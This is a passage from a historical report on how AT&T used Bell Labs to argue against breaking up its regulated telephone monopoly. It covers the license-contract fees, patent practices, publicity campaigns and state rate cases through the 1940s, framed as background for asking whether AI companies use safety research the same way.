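# Bell Labs as AT&T's Defence of Its Monopoly, and Whether AI Companies Use Safety Research the Same Way

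## How did the Bell System work, and how was it regulated?

The Bell System was the group of companies that ran most of the American telephone network for about a century, until its breakup in 1984. Its parent company was the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), and its research arm was Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, where physicists invented the transistor. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T held a monopoly that governments accepted and regulated. When officials proposed to cut the company back, AT&T argued that Bell Labs' research served the public and depended on the company's size and structure, so the company should stay whole. This report calls that the research argument. The companies that train the most capable AI systems also face regulators and competition authorities, and they now do safety research, which means work on making those systems behave as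 intended and on measuring and preventing the harm they could do. It is hard to judge whether they use this research as AT&T used Bell Labs without knowing how the telephone monopoly worked.

### The four parts

AT&T, the parent company, raised capital from the public, owned most of the shares in the other companies, set general policy, and ran the long-distance network through a department called Long Lines. The operating companies, such as Pacific Telephone and New York Telephone, provided local service and billed customers. Iardella (1964) counted 23 of them in *Western Electric and the Bell System*, a book that Western Electric published for its new managers. AT&T had a majority stake in 21 of these companies and a minority stake in the other two. Western Electric, the manufacturing subsidiary, made the telephones, switches and other equipment, and AT&T owned 99.82% of its stock. Bell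 Labs did the research and designed much of what Western Electric made.

Telephone customers paid the operating companies, which spent part of their receipts on wages and upkeep, part on equipment from Western Electric, and a small percentage on a fee to AT&T under an agreement called the license contract. As a shareholder, AT&T also collected dividends from the operating companies and Western Electric. Bell Labs worked at cost. Within the System, AT&T paid it for research and for planning new systems, while Western Electric paid it to design particular apparatus.

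Technology moved in the opposite direction, as Iardella illustrated with the transistor. Researchers studying semiconductors discovered the transistor effect. A development group turned it into a reliable device that a factory could make cheaply, and systems engineers then planned communications equipment around it. Other development engineers built working hardware from those plans, Western Electric manufactured it, and the operating companies put it into service.

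The operating companies' standard supply contract with Western Electric stated that they were not obliged to buy from it, and Iardella's book attributed Western Electric's sales to good products and low prices. But AT&T owned both Western Electric and most of the buyers, so large sales are weak evidence that the products would have won in an open market. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) wrote in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which gave it more than 90% of American production of telecommunications equipment. In 1956 the Bell System owned or controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones.

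AT&T was then the largest private corporation in the world by assets. Watzinger and colleagues also report that in 1956 it had 598,000 employees and $2.9 billion in operating revenue, about 1% of American GDP. But $2.9 billion was 1% of GDP in 1949 and much less in 1956, so these figures probably understate the company's size in the mid-1950s.

### Bell Labs

AT&T and Western Electric formed Bell Labs on 1 January 1925 by combining Western Electric's engineering department with part of AT&T's. Each took half the shares. By 1950 the laboratory employed 6,000 people. A third of them were professional scientists and engineers, roughly 1% of all those in the country. Its staff produced the transistor in 1947, information theory (the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry) in 1948, the solar cell in 1954 and the Unix operating system in 1969.

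Those results made the laboratory famous for basic science, but in 1964 only about 12% of its technical staff worked in the research departments. Around 70% worked in development, doing detailed engineering for the telephone network and for military projects such as the Nike missiles. An argument about what the public would lose without Bell Labs could therefore be about the small group doing open-ended science or the much larger one designing equipment for the Labs' owners.

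AT&T had a defensive use for research from early on. Gabel (1969), in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*, quoted an internal memorandum of 1927 in which J. E. Otterson named the defence of AT&T's position in telephony as a primary purpose of the company. Otterson recommended continued research in the "no man's land" between telephony and neighbouring industries, so that AT&T would always have something to trade with potential rivals. The memorandum is good evidence of motive, but it has no bearing on the quality of the science.

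### From competition to one system

AT&T faced competition before it became a regulated monopoly. Alexander Graham Bell's patents protected the company and its predecessors until 1893–94, and in those years it charged high prices and grew slowly. Gabel put the average return on the stockholders' investment at nearly 46%, while the number of telephones rose by about 6% a year. Once the patents expired, independent companies set up exchanges across the country, first in places that Bell had neglected and then in cities it already served. By 1907 the independents had 3.0 million telephones and Bell had 3.1 million. Bell's average revenue per telephone fell from $88 a year in 1895 to $43 in 1907, and its return on investment fell to around 8%.

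Theodore Vail, who became president of AT&T in 1907, denied that competition had brought Bell's rates down. He pointed out that rates had fallen about as far in towns where Bell had no rival, and concluded that the company's own savings must be the cause. Gabel replied that Bell had achieved nothing comparable while its patents kept rivals out. Gabel's argument seems better, since a company may well cut prices in one town because it expects a competitor there next year.

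One serious drawback of competition was that rival exchanges generally refused to connect with each other. A subscriber to one could not call a subscriber to the other, so many businesses rented two telephones. How much harm this did is debatable. Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997) cited the independents' figures for Indianapolis, where a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a second company arrived, it paid $94 for both services and could reach 21,000. Even so, merchants' associations in several large cities campaigned against what they called dual service.

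Vail built his case on that complaint. His slogan, "One System, One Policy, Universal Service", first appeared in AT&T's annual report for 1907. Mueller showed that "universal" meant that every telephone user could call every other, not yet that every home would have a cheap telephone. Vail reasoned that a telephone is worth more the more people it can reach, and that rival exchanges split those people up. In his view, linking exchanges under separate managements would leave the network without a common technical standard and let small rivals live off Bell's larger network. He therefore wanted one system under one management.

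Vail answered the objection that a single company could charge what it liked by accepting public regulation, which AT&T had previously opposed. The newspaper story *For Public Control* reported his view that regulation had "come to stay", and added that nobody in financial circles had expected him to be so frank. His acceptance was conditional on commissions controlling rates and service but leaving management to the managers. He also wrote in the annual report for 1910 that, in return for control, "there should also be state protection" from competitors who served only the profitable customers.

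Something close to this arrangement came about without a signed contract. Between 1910 and 1920, thirty-one states gave commissions authority over telephone companies. In 1910 Congress put interstate service under the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator, which dealt with telephone rates in only four cases over the next 24 years. Gabel concluded that AT&T had used regulation to escape competition. Mueller gave more weight to demand from users, and noted that large independents were still in business when federal and state officials allowed the mergers, which they had the legal means to stop. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since AT&T worked for the outcome it wanted and found many willing partners.

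### The Kingsbury Commitment and the FCC

The settlement nearly collapsed in 1913. Vail had been buying up independents and had taken control of Western Union, the telegraph company. Federal lawyers thought his planned purchases in Ohio violated antitrust law, and the Postmaster General wanted the government to own the long-distance lines. On 19 December, AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised the Attorney General in a letter that AT&T would give up its controlling stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independent exchanges use its long-distance lines. In a letter to the Attorney General the same day, *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, President Wilson (1913) called it "very gratifying" that the company had volunteered to adjust its business to competition.

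The Kingsbury Commitment, as people came to call it, did little for competition. AT&T gave up Western Union, but its offer of long-distance connections covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, while 95% of calls went shorter distances. It also added a fee of ten cents a call to the normal charge. Mueller found no sign that any sizeable independent took up the offer. The ban on purchases held up hundreds of pending deals, but within a few years the Justice Department was letting Bell and the independents swap territories so that each had a town to itself. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which allowed competing telephone companies to merge. The independents' own association supported the act, as many independents wanted to sell.

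The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), a case about later telephone law, that regulators could once play one company off against another to get lower rates. That became almost impossible when a single company served nearly every town.

Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934 and gave it authority over interstate telephone service, while the states kept authority over local service and calls within their borders. The FCC soon opened a long investigation of AT&T, led by Commissioner Paul Walker. According to Time's *Faults Found*, Walker asked for the power to regulate Western Electric as a public utility, and AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, called the investigation "one-sided from start to finish". Gifford had some grounds for complaint, since Walker had not let the company cross-examine witnesses, according to the website History of Computer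 Communications. The commission's final report, in June 1939, was milder than Walker's draft. Western Electric stayed outside direct rate regulation, and in 1964 its managers' handbook still described public control of its prices and profits as indirect.

### How a commission set telephone rates

A rate case is a proceeding in which a utility commission decides what a regulated company may charge. The legal standard was that rates be "just and reasonable", which in practice meant high enough to keep investors willing to supply capital and low enough not to gouge customers. Commissions worked from a simple formula:

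allowed revenue = operating expenses + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

Operating expenses are the costs of running the service for a year, including wages, repairs, taxes and depreciation. The capital invested, or rate base, is mainly the buildings, wires and switches, less the depreciation already charged. Courts and companies fought for decades over how to value it. In 1898 the Supreme Court required commissions to use the "fair value" of the property, which nobody could determine precisely. The Court did not clearly allow them to use what the company had actually and prudently spent until 1944.

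Suppose an operating company has $100 million invested and yearly operating expenses of $40 million, and the commission allows a 6% return. The company's allowed revenue is $46 million ($40 million for expenses plus a $6 million return), and the commission approves telephone rates that should bring in that much. The company then starts spending another $1 million a year on research.

| $ million a year | No research | Commission accepts the cost | Commission refuses the cost |
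|---|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses the company pays | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Revenue from customers | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| Left for investors | 6 | 6 | 5 |

If the commission accepts the research as an operating expense, customers pay the full $1 million through higher rates and the investors still earn $6 million. If the commission refuses, which lawyers call a disallowance, the $1 million comes out of the investors' return. A regulated company therefore has reason to care whether officials think its laboratory benefits telephone users. Real cases were less exact, because rates stayed in force until the next case and the company kept any surplus or bore any shortfall in the meantime.

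Equipment counted toward the other half of the formula, the rate base. If the company paid Western Electric $1 million for a switch, that amount was added to the rate base, and customers paid a 6% return on it as well as its depreciation over the years. AT&T would therefore have gained twice from an inflated price, through Western Electric's profit and through the return on a larger rate base. Commissions could refuse to count imprudent spending, but the utilities held the relevant information, and the U.S. Supreme Court judged in its 2002 opinion that the rule against imprudent investment had often failed to restrain them.

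### How an antitrust suit differs

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and forbids companies to monopolise a market or try to. Having a monopoly is not in itself an offence. The government must show that the company gained or kept it by shutting out rivals, for instance by binding customers to buy only from it or refusing to license essential patents. When the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric in January 1949, it accused them of using both methods in the market for telephone equipment.

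An antitrust suit put far more at risk than a rate case did. A commission set prices for the next few years, and at worst it normally left the company with less revenue than it wanted. In an antitrust suit, a federal judge who found that the company had broken the law could order it to sell off a subsidiary or license its patents to competitors. The government and the company could also settle through a consent decree, a court order on agreed terms without a verdict. Before a commission, AT&T had to justify the cost of Bell Labs to the people paying for it, but in an antitrust court it could argue that a breakup would destroy Bell Labs.

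## What did AT&T say its laboratory did for the public?

The research argument consists of four separate claims:

- Benefit: the laboratory's research improves telephone service and helps the wider public.
- Integration: the research succeeds because one company owns the laboratory, the factory and the network.
- Funding: only a company with protection from competitors can afford research on this scale.
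- Breakup: splitting the company would destroy the laboratory.

Someone could accept the benefit claim and reject the other three, since the transistor is useful no matter who owns Western Electric. Only the breakup claim gives a judge a reason not to break up AT&T, and it is plausible only if the research needed common ownership or protected earnings. AT&T's leaders took about forty years to combine all four claims.

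### How the argument developed

Vail first made the integration claim when AT&T had little research to show. Galambos (1992), in *Theodore N. Vail and the role of innovation*, quoted him as saying in 1908 that no collection of separate companies could match the service of Bell's "interdependent, intercommunicating universal system". Vail then mainly meant that common standards let exchanges connect. He assumed that new inventions would come from outside the company and Bell's engineers would study and adapt them.

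Within two years he was pointing to Bell's "extensive laboratories and experimental departments". Around 1915, when AT&T opened a telephone line from New York to San Francisco, he linked research to the case for an integrated system. He said that anyone might have a good idea, but "no individual unaided" could make a success of it in a network with countless parts across the country. In his view, that required Bell's scientists and engineers to work closely with the people who ran the lines.

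This argument supports central planning of the network more than common ownership of everything in it. A new amplifier does have to work with the cables, switches and telephones already in place. But Vail let independent companies connect to Bell's lines and buy Western Electric's equipment, so he evidently thought separate firms could keep to a common standard.

The funding claim was vaguer in Vail's day. In 1908 he said that Bell needed "enough surplus" to pay for any new plant that progress made desirable. He was arguing for healthy earnings to pay for equipment, not specifically for research. But in 1910 he also asked for state protection from competitors, and together these statements come close to the later claim that a protected monopoly pays for progress.

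AT&T warned that its business would be ruined before it warned about harm to Bell Labs. In May 1934 Senator Clarence Dill told the Senate that Walter Gifford, AT&T's president, had insisted that a measure aimed at the company "would wreck" its business. The warning about Bell Labs became prominent in the antitrust suit of 1949, when AT&T also argued that national defence depended on the laboratory. In the last antitrust case, which ran from 1974 to 1982, the organisation of Bell Labs was an important theme of the expert testimony, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the United States of America v. American Telephone & Telegraph*.

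By then the laboratory's record had made it hard to dispute that its work benefited the public. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* credited much of that record to Mervin Kelly, who directed the transistor project and then built Bell Labs into the country's leading centre of industrial research. AT&T's companies also kept advertising the benefits of integration. Many Western Electric advertisements used the motto "We work best because we work together", according to Iardella's *Western Electric and the Bell System*.

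### The publicity programme

In 1908 AT&T began a large publicity campaign, which Richard R. John, a historian of American communications, described in an essay for ProMarket. The company filled magazines with advertisements meant mainly to persuade readers that a privately owned telephone company was a public service. In a 1915 speech, Nathan Kingsbury called the "formation and control of public opinion" the great purpose of modern publicity.

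The line to San Francisco suited the campaign because it associated AT&T with technical progress at a time when some members of Congress wanted the government to buy the telephone network. John thought the line had minimal economic importance, because long-distance calls were a luxury for the rich and nearly all of Bell's business was local or regional.

Most of what historians know about how the programme worked comes from the federal investigation of the 1930s. Investigators for the FCC's *Report on Control of Telephone Communications* (1937) went through the files of AT&T and three of its operating companies and copied more than 12,500 documents. They counted 398 people in the Bell companies' information departments in October 1935. They also drew up their own list of ten aims for the publicity, including defending the System's existing organisation, its telephone rates, Western Electric's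 prices and the license contract payments.

Research is not on that list. The closest items are the license contract, which paid for research among other things, and the idea that Bell's service was as efficient as "the progress of the art will permit". So research probably supported AT&T's political case in the 1920s and early 1930s without being central to it.

Some executives hoped that public goodwill would spare them from arguing their case at length. E. K. Hall, a vice president, told a company conference in 1921 that if the public really liked telephone people, commissions would take the company's word when it asked for higher rates. The investigators concluded that the Bell System wanted to "lull the public" instead of winning on the merits. That is a little unfair to Hall, who also told his audience to explain the company's case to the public and wanted to win popularity largely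 through courteous staff.

The operating companies also paid for publicity that they did not control. In the 1920s, electric, gas, street railway and telephone companies supported joint state public utility information committees, which spread material favourable to the utilities. The investigators found that Bell companies paid these committees $189,513.58 between 1926 and 1935, a tiny sum for a company of AT&T's size. They paid most of it in the first three years.

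Nearly all the Bell companies stopped paying in 1928 and 1929, while the Federal Trade Commission was exposing the electricity industry's propaganda. The Trade Commission thought AT&T had left because it disapproved of the electricity companies' attempts to censor schoolbooks. The FCC's investigators doubted this. They had found a May 1928 letter in which Arthur Page, AT&T's vice president for publicity, mentioned the newspaper coverage and asked whether Bell should belong to publicity organisations outside its control. But Page wrote that he was raising the question "again", so bad press was probably not his only reason.

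AT&T preferred to approach teachers and authors itself. In January 1925 William Banning, an assistant vice president, wrote that the company itself should supply publishers with information about the telephone industry, and he included "development and research" among the subjects. Nathaniel Guernsey, for many years AT&T's general counsel, gave at least 83 lectures or series of lectures at 37 or more colleges between 1916 and 1933. He usually spoke about the regulation of utilities and the valuation of their property. AT&T paid for the lectures, and local Bell lawyers usually solicited the invitations. One law school dean who had heard the lectures called them "rather thinly veiled propaganda". Guernsey protested that he had been completely open.

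AT&T and Ohio Bell gave more personal attention to C. A. Wright, a professor of electrical engineering at Ohio State University. In 1921 AT&T objected to a bulletin he had written on telephone rates, and he agreed to let Ohio Bell's engineers reword parts of it. AT&T then dropped the revision because a corrected bulletin would have looked as if the company endorsed it. In 1924 Ohio Bell invited him to a conference in New York for professors whose engineering schools were to receive Bell equipment. In 1926, after a visit from an Ohio Bell official, he changed the subject of a radio talk from "Telephone Rates" to "Telephone Service".

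Guernsey's lectures and the pressure on Wright concerned rates and valuation. They are good evidence of how AT&T tried to influence expert opinion, but only indirect evidence of how it used the laboratory.

N. R. Danielian, an economist at the FCC, pointed out in 1939 that AT&T had also subsidised almost every book then in print about the company, beginning with Herbert Casson's *History of the Telephone* (1910). According to Danielian, Macmillan withdrew from another, Arthur Pound's *The Telephone Idea* (1926), because it judged the book to be Bell propaganda. Page wrote in a 1941 reply that the Bell System "has no political influence and wants none". John observed that this is hard to reconcile with the company's lobbying of legislatures and commissions.

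### The federal investigation and the patents

Congress appropriated $1.5 million for the telephone investigation, and AT&T responded publicly at every stage. Time reported that Gifford used the company's annual report to give his side shortly before the investigators' findings reached Congress. Time itself described AT&T as "probably the best run and most benevolent" of American monopolies. Page was still complaining in 1941, when the Heinl Radio Business Letter, a trade newsletter, printed his charge that the investigation's methods were "calculated to create discord, destroy morale and frighten investors".

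Walker challenged the integration claim in his 1938 draft report. According to History of Computer Communications, he wanted the Bell companies to put all their purchases out to competitive bidding. Western Electric would then have had to compete for orders from companies that AT&T owned. If common ownership produced better and cheaper equipment, Western Electric should have won most of those orders. The commissioners unanimously adopted the milder final report, the FCC's *Investigation of telephone industry in United States* (1939).

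An invention helps the public only if somebody uses it. The investigation also found that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used 4,225 of the inventions, or about 46%. Time reported that Walker's draft accused AT&T of holding back improvements for years, including the modern handset, to avoid huge losses on its existing equipment.

In *Patents and the New Trust Problem*, Borkin, an economist in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued more broadly that large companies collected patents to block new developments and keep competitors "fenced in". A small firm could rarely afford to fight a patent suit, so even a doubtful patent could deter it.

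*Recordation of Patent Agreements* (Daniels, Edwards and Allen, 1958) summarises the 1935 hearings at which AT&T gave its side to a House committee. The communications companies denied that they had developed their patents to create or keep a monopoly. They said that several industries needed the same basic inventions, and that technical progress would suffer if companies could not license patents to one another. Small firms told the committee that patent suits, or threats of them, had driven them out of business, but they too generally accepted that the industry needed such licences.

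The committee was considering a bill that would have made companies file their patent agreements with the government. Frank Jewett, the president of Bell Labs, had no basic objection, but he thought filing would be expensive and would invite complaints from "any disgruntled persons". George Folk, AT&T's patent attorney, disliked the bill's wording but favoured making the agreements public, because antitrust violations would then be easier to discover. AT&T was evidently not desperate to keep its agreements secret, but that does little to answer the small firms' complaint, which was about lawsuits.

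The 5,030 inventions that Bell did not use are weak evidence of suppression by themselves, because a laboratory that wants a better switch may design and patent five, then build the best one. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004) accounts for this by defining suppression as shelving an invention that others would like to use and that is at least as good as anything already in use. To apply that test to Bell's patents, somebody would have to compare thousands of rejected devices with the ones the company chose.

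The law also did not oblige AT&T to use its patents. *Patent Nonuse and the Role of Public Interest* (Saunders, 2002) describes a 1908 case in which a paper-bag manufacturer had patented an improved machine but did not use or license it, because replacing its old machines would have cost too much. The Supreme Court still let the company enforce the patent. AT&T's alleged reason for delaying the handset was much the same. The delay may have saved customers some money at first, since telephone rates had to cover the depreciation of old equipment. But a company with competitors would have risked losing customers by waiting, and AT&T had few competitors. Any such delay counts against AT&T's claim that its laboratory benefited the public, however good the laboratory was.

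### Why did AT&T do the research?

AT&T had ordinary business reasons to pay for research. When Vail took over in 1907, the operating companies used different kinds of equipment, and many of their engineers ignored the parent company's advice. AT&T's chief engineer, Hammond Hayes, had complained a year earlier that they often replaced his department's specifications with improper ones. Vail told the president of Western Electric that some of its equipment was reportedly "in every way inferior" and that he must fix this before trying to sell to the independents. These complaints are better evidence of AT&T's motives than its advertisements, because they passed between managers who had no need to persuade one another that the company served the public.

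Vail also began his presidency by sharply cutting the research staff and moving those who remained closer to manufacturing. This suggests he did not value research mainly for show, although AT&T was short of money and he may have had little choice.

Galambos emphasised management and engineering. Economic theory predicts that a monopoly will be slow to innovate, but he credited Vail with building an exception. His evidence includes the System's productivity (its output for a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs), which grew by 3.8% a year from 1947 to 1979, against 1.8% in the private economy as a whole. Galambos called his evidence "spotty", and he was right to be careful. Productivity can rise simply because a network grows, and there was no rival national telephone system to compare with Bell's.

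John argued that politics created the markets in which Bell succeeded, and that Bell's publicists spent decades persuading people of the opposite. In his account, the antitrust settlement of 1913, the Kingsbury Commitment, gave the telephone companies financial stability, which encouraged them to invest for the long term. He found the rise of Bell Labs hard to imagine without it. If he is right, the funding claim is partly true, because protection helped pay for research. But the protection came from the government, which could have attached conditions to it or found another way to support research.

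The two historians come closest to disagreeing about the San Francisco line. Galambos saw it as the culmination of Vail's engineering strategy, because it required an electronic repeater, a device that amplifies a fading signal, which AT&T's own engineers had developed. John saw it as a publicity triumph that hardly affected the telephone business. The two views are compatible, because the engineers solved a real problem and AT&T then got more political value than revenue from the solution.

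Showing that politics drove the research itself would require evidence that AT&T chose its projects differently because of regulators or Congress, for instance by funding something mainly to impress them or by raising the laboratory's budget whenever they threatened the company. The publicity files contain plenty about how AT&T presented itself, but that is separate from how it chose what to study. Otterson's 1927 memorandum concerned bargaining with rival companies, not with regulators. AT&T did a good deal of such bargaining. Curtiss (1940), in *The American Telephone and Telegraph Co*, a hostile review of Danielian's book in a Marxist magazine, reported that AT&T held licences to 6,725 patents on top of the roughly 9,000 it owned. Most likely, AT&T did research to run and protect its telephone business, and its executives and lawyers later found a political use for the results.

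Basic physics fits this account least easily. The legal scholar Tim Wu, writing in Communications of the ACM, gave the example of Clinton Davisson, a Bell Labs physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1937 for showing that matter behaves like a wave. It is hard to see what shareholders gained from that, and Wu suggested that the company acted partly from noblesse oblige, a sense that its privileged position carried duties. A simpler possibility is that managers could not predict which physics would be useful, and a monopoly could afford to wait. But their tolerance had limits, and AT&T stopped its research on magnetic recording in the 1930s because managers feared that people would say less on the telephone if they could be recorded.

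## How did telephone customers pay for Bell Labs, and what did regulators allow?

Telephone customers paid for most of AT&T's telephone research through their monthly bills. The bills covered the fee that each operating company owed AT&T under the license contract, and AT&T spent part of that fee on Bell Labs. They also covered the equipment that the operating companies bought from Western Electric, at prices that included the cost of designing it at Bell Labs. State commissions argued with AT&T about these charges for more than half a century.

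### The license contract

The contract began as a lease. Lusk (1950), in *Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co. v. Flagg*, an opinion of the Oregon Supreme Court, traced it to 1880, when AT&T's predecessor agreed to rent telephones to Pacific Telephone's predecessor and to defend it in patent suits. By the 1940s AT&T had promised Pacific six things:

- the right to use AT&T's patents, with protection against claims of infringement
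- continuing research on telephony, and the right to use the results
- arrangements for making and buying equipment at reasonable prices
- advice on engineering, accounting, law and personnel, and help in raising money
- a staff of specialists, so that Pacific did not need its own
- connections with the other Bell companies

AT&T had the same contract with its other American operating companies. It charged each company a percentage of revenue for the whole package, so the price did not show what the research cost.

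Buckalew, Czamanski and McDermott, in *Toward an Analysis of Telephone License Contracts and Measured Rates*, a 1979 consultants' report for Maryland's utility commission, dated the percentage fee to 1902. It changed as follows:

| From | Fee | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 4.5% of revenue | Included the rent of telephone instruments |
| January 1926 | 4% | Followed criticism of AT&T's profit on the fee |
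| End of 1927 | 2% | Operating companies bought the instruments |
| January 1929 | 1.5% | |
| October 1948 | 1% | Came during a dispute with California |
| October 1974 | A share of AT&T's costs | Could reach 2.5% of revenue |

In 1925 AT&T collected $30.2 million in fees and spent $26.5 million on the services they covered. The difference angered regulators and the public, and AT&T lowered the fee. The cut at the end of 1927 saved the operating companies less than it appears to, because they now had to buy, repair and replace telephones that they had previously rented. AT&T also kept the right to raise Pacific's fee to 2.5% on four months' notice, without Pacific's consent.

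For rate-making, the fee was an operating expense, so customers covered it in full unless a commission objected. A percentage fee also had an odd property. If a company needs revenue C for its other expenses and its investors' return, and the fee is a fraction f of revenue, its total revenue R must be

R = C + fR, or R = C ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose C is $46 million and the fee is 1.5%. The company needs $46.70 million from its customers, and about $700,000 of that goes to AT&T. If wages then rise by $5 million and the commission lets the company recover them, the fee rises by about $76,000, although AT&T does no additional work.

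The fee was small on any one bill. In 1920 the Illinois commission put it at $2.10 a year for each telephone in Chicago, or at most 18 cents a month. Across the city it came to about $1.7 million in 1923.

### The laboratory work that Western Electric paid for

Bell Labs divided its work into two accounts, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979). AT&T paid for "research and fundamental development", which covered basic and applied research, network planning, checks on equipment quality, and patent work. It recovered the cost through the license contract. Western Electric paid for "specific development and design", which meant turning a feasible idea into a particular product, testing prototypes, and giving the factory the information it needed. Kenneth McKay, an executive vice president of Bell Labs, testified that the second account took about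 45% of the laboratory's effort.

The work AT&T paid for could be hard to distinguish from the work Western Electric paid for. AT&T paid for a project called "Fundamental Development of Magnetic Devices", Western Electric paid for one called "Development and Design of Magnetic Devices", and people in the same department worked on both.

Western Electric recovered its share in the price of equipment, which became part of the operating companies' rate base. Suppose $1 million of design work goes into the price of equipment that lasts twenty years, and the commission allows a 6% return. Each year, customers pay $50,000 in depreciation plus 6% of the undepreciated balance at the start of that year. Over twenty years they pay the $1 million plus a return of about $630,000. If AT&T had charged for the same work through the license contract, customers would have paid $1 million at once.

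So telephone customers still paid for a project after it moved from AT&T's account to Western Electric's, but the move spread the cost over time and made any outside buyers of the equipment share it. When Western Electric had competitors, the move also raised the price the company had to charge to cover its costs.

### Smith v. Illinois Bell

The legal rule for judging these payments came from a case about coin telephones. In August 1923 the Illinois commission lowered the rates for four classes of coin-box service in Chicago. Illinois Bell, which was 99% owned by AT&T, sued, arguing that the new rates were so low that they confiscated its property. A federal court blocked the reduction during the case, and by January 1930 the company was holding more than $11 million that it might have to refund.

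The license fee mattered because an inflated fee would make Illinois Bell look poorer than it was. In 1923 the company paid AT&T $1,724,000 in license fees for its Chicago business. It estimated that supplying its own telephones would have cost $709,000, which left $1,015,000 for research, advice and everything else. The city's side wanted the court to reject that whole amount, but the trial court thought the case for allowing it was strong.

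In *Smith v. Illinois Bell* (1930), Chief Justice Hughes saw "no reason to doubt that valuable services were rendered". But the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back because the trial court had not determined what the services cost AT&T, or how much of that cost belonged to telephone service within Illinois.

The difference between cost and value is especially large for research, because one laboratory can serve twenty companies almost as easily as it can serve one. If the test had been what each company would have spent on its own laboratory, AT&T could have collected the cost of Bell Labs many times over while still charging each company less than that amount. An independent buyer might have negotiated a lower price, but AT&T owned nearly all of Illinois Bell.

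Hughes applied similar reasoning to Western Electric. The trial court had accepted the company's prices partly because its average profit on all its business had not exceeded 7% over fourteen years, and partly because other manufacturers charged more. Hughes replied that Western Electric was "virtually the manufacturing department" of the Bell System and also did a great deal of other business. Its overall average could therefore hide a high profit on sales to Bell companies. He required a specific finding on the profit from those sales.

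After 1930, AT&T had to show what its research cost, not just that it was useful. The argument then shifted to which costs the company could count.

### The California dispute

California's commission took up the question in a rate case it decided in April 1948. The fee on Pacific Telephone's California business had risen from $1,245,000 in 1937 to $2,821,000 in 1946. Three interim rate increases that the commission had recently granted Pacific added about $330,000 a year to the fee, with no appreciable increase in services. At 1.5%, that corresponds to about $22 million a year in extra telephone revenue. Pacific's full request would have added more than $600,000 to the fee.

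Three witnesses proposed very different charges. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 42529* of February 1949 quotes the commission's earlier account of their testimony. H. C. Gretz, an assistant comptroller of AT&T, calculated that serving California had cost AT&T more than $4 million in 1946. He assigned about 97% of the expenses of AT&T's headquarters staff, the General Department, to the operating companies and Long Lines. He also claimed a return on $173 million of capital, including $127 million that AT&T kept available in case the companies needed it.

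The commission's research engineer, Mr Mors, accepted that AT&T provided valuable services. But AT&T was also Pacific's main shareholder, and he thought telephone customers should not pay the costs of managing AT&T's investments. AT&T had no separate record of those costs, so he estimated them from other utility groups in which one company held the shares and another provided the services. He rejected the return on the $127 million. He also found that AT&T received the fee almost four weeks before it had to pay its expenses, so its investors did not need to advance working cash.

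E. A. Hosmer, speaking for several cities around Los Angeles, wanted regulators to allow none of the charge for Bell Labs. He proposed that Western Electric bear the cost instead and recover it through its equipment prices.

The commission adopted Mors's figures and allowed about $1,850,000 for service within California. Gretz's $4 million also covered interstate service, so comparing the two amounts directly exaggerates the disagreement. With interstate service included, Mors's figure for 1946 was $2,395,000, about 15% less than Pacific had paid.

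Most of the dispute was about AT&T's costs as an investor, its taxes and its idle money. In this first ruling, the commission did not take up Hosmer's proposal, and it described payments for Bell Labs' services as proper costs, within the limits it had set.

The commission also told Pacific to propose a new arrangement with AT&T by 1 July 1948. Pacific reported that AT&T had refused $1,850,000 because its costs were higher. In August the commission ordered Pacific to explain why it should not stop paying under the contract and instead order each service in writing, in advance and at cost. AT&T cut the fee from 1.5% to 1% from 1 October. The hearings took fifteen days and produced 1,675 pages of transcript.

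Pacific's defence relied heavily on research. It argued that nobody could order "inventions and ideas" by requisition, and that the contract gave it a "continuous flow" of improvements. It said most of the work helped every operating company at once, so all of them should share the cost. Pacific also argued that it could not get most of the services elsewhere, and that the rest would cost more. If it stopped paying, it said, AT&T could end the contract, which would harm the public.

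The point about requisitions was good, because a company cannot specify an invention that nobody has made yet. The warning about losing the contract was weaker, because AT&T owned 87.93% of Pacific and would have been cutting off its own subsidiary. Sharing the cost also didn't require a percentage fee. AT&T charged its own Long Lines department by allocated cost, and the commission asked why Pacific should be treated differently.

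In its ruling of February 1949, the month after the Justice Department filed its antitrust suit, the commission called the percentage fee a "false measuring rod". It found that Pacific had no independent judgment in its dealings with AT&T, and that the evidence did not support Pacific's claim that the services were worth more than it paid. It forbade Pacific to pay more than the services' reasonable cost or reasonable value, whichever was lower, and set an initial limit of $2,250,000 a year for service within the state. It also required Pacific to itemise its payments every two months. The commission did not impose advance requisitions but left open the option of doing so later.

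The fee at the new rate would have been about $2.5 million, so the two sides were by then only $250,000 apart. The commission called the amount "wholly beside the point" and said it was concerned with the method.

The California Supreme Court annulled the order a year later by five votes to two. Writing for the majority in *Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co. v. Public Utilities Com*, Traynor (1950) held that the commission could refuse to count an excessive payment when it set telephone rates, but could not dictate the terms of Pacific's contract. He reasoned that almost every contract affects a utility's costs, so if that were enough to give the commission control, it could take over the management of every utility in California. The legislature could grant the commission more power over contracts between affiliated companies, but had not done so.

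Justice Carter, dissenting, thought that a commission with power to reject a payment afterwards should be able to "lock the door before the horse is stolen". This seems sensible for a contract in which AT&T effectively negotiated with itself. But Traynor answered that customers would not bear any payment the commission disallowed, since it would come out of Pacific's profits.

Pacific had not asked the court to overturn the disallowance itself, so the commission could still decide what customers paid, and AT&T kept its contract.

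### Oregon, Washington and Kansas

Oregon's utilities commissioner tried much the same reform. He rejected a proposed payment of $363,000 for 1948 and told Pacific to order services individually and pay their actual cost. He modelled this on Ebasco Services, which advised electricity companies and billed each for the work it requested.

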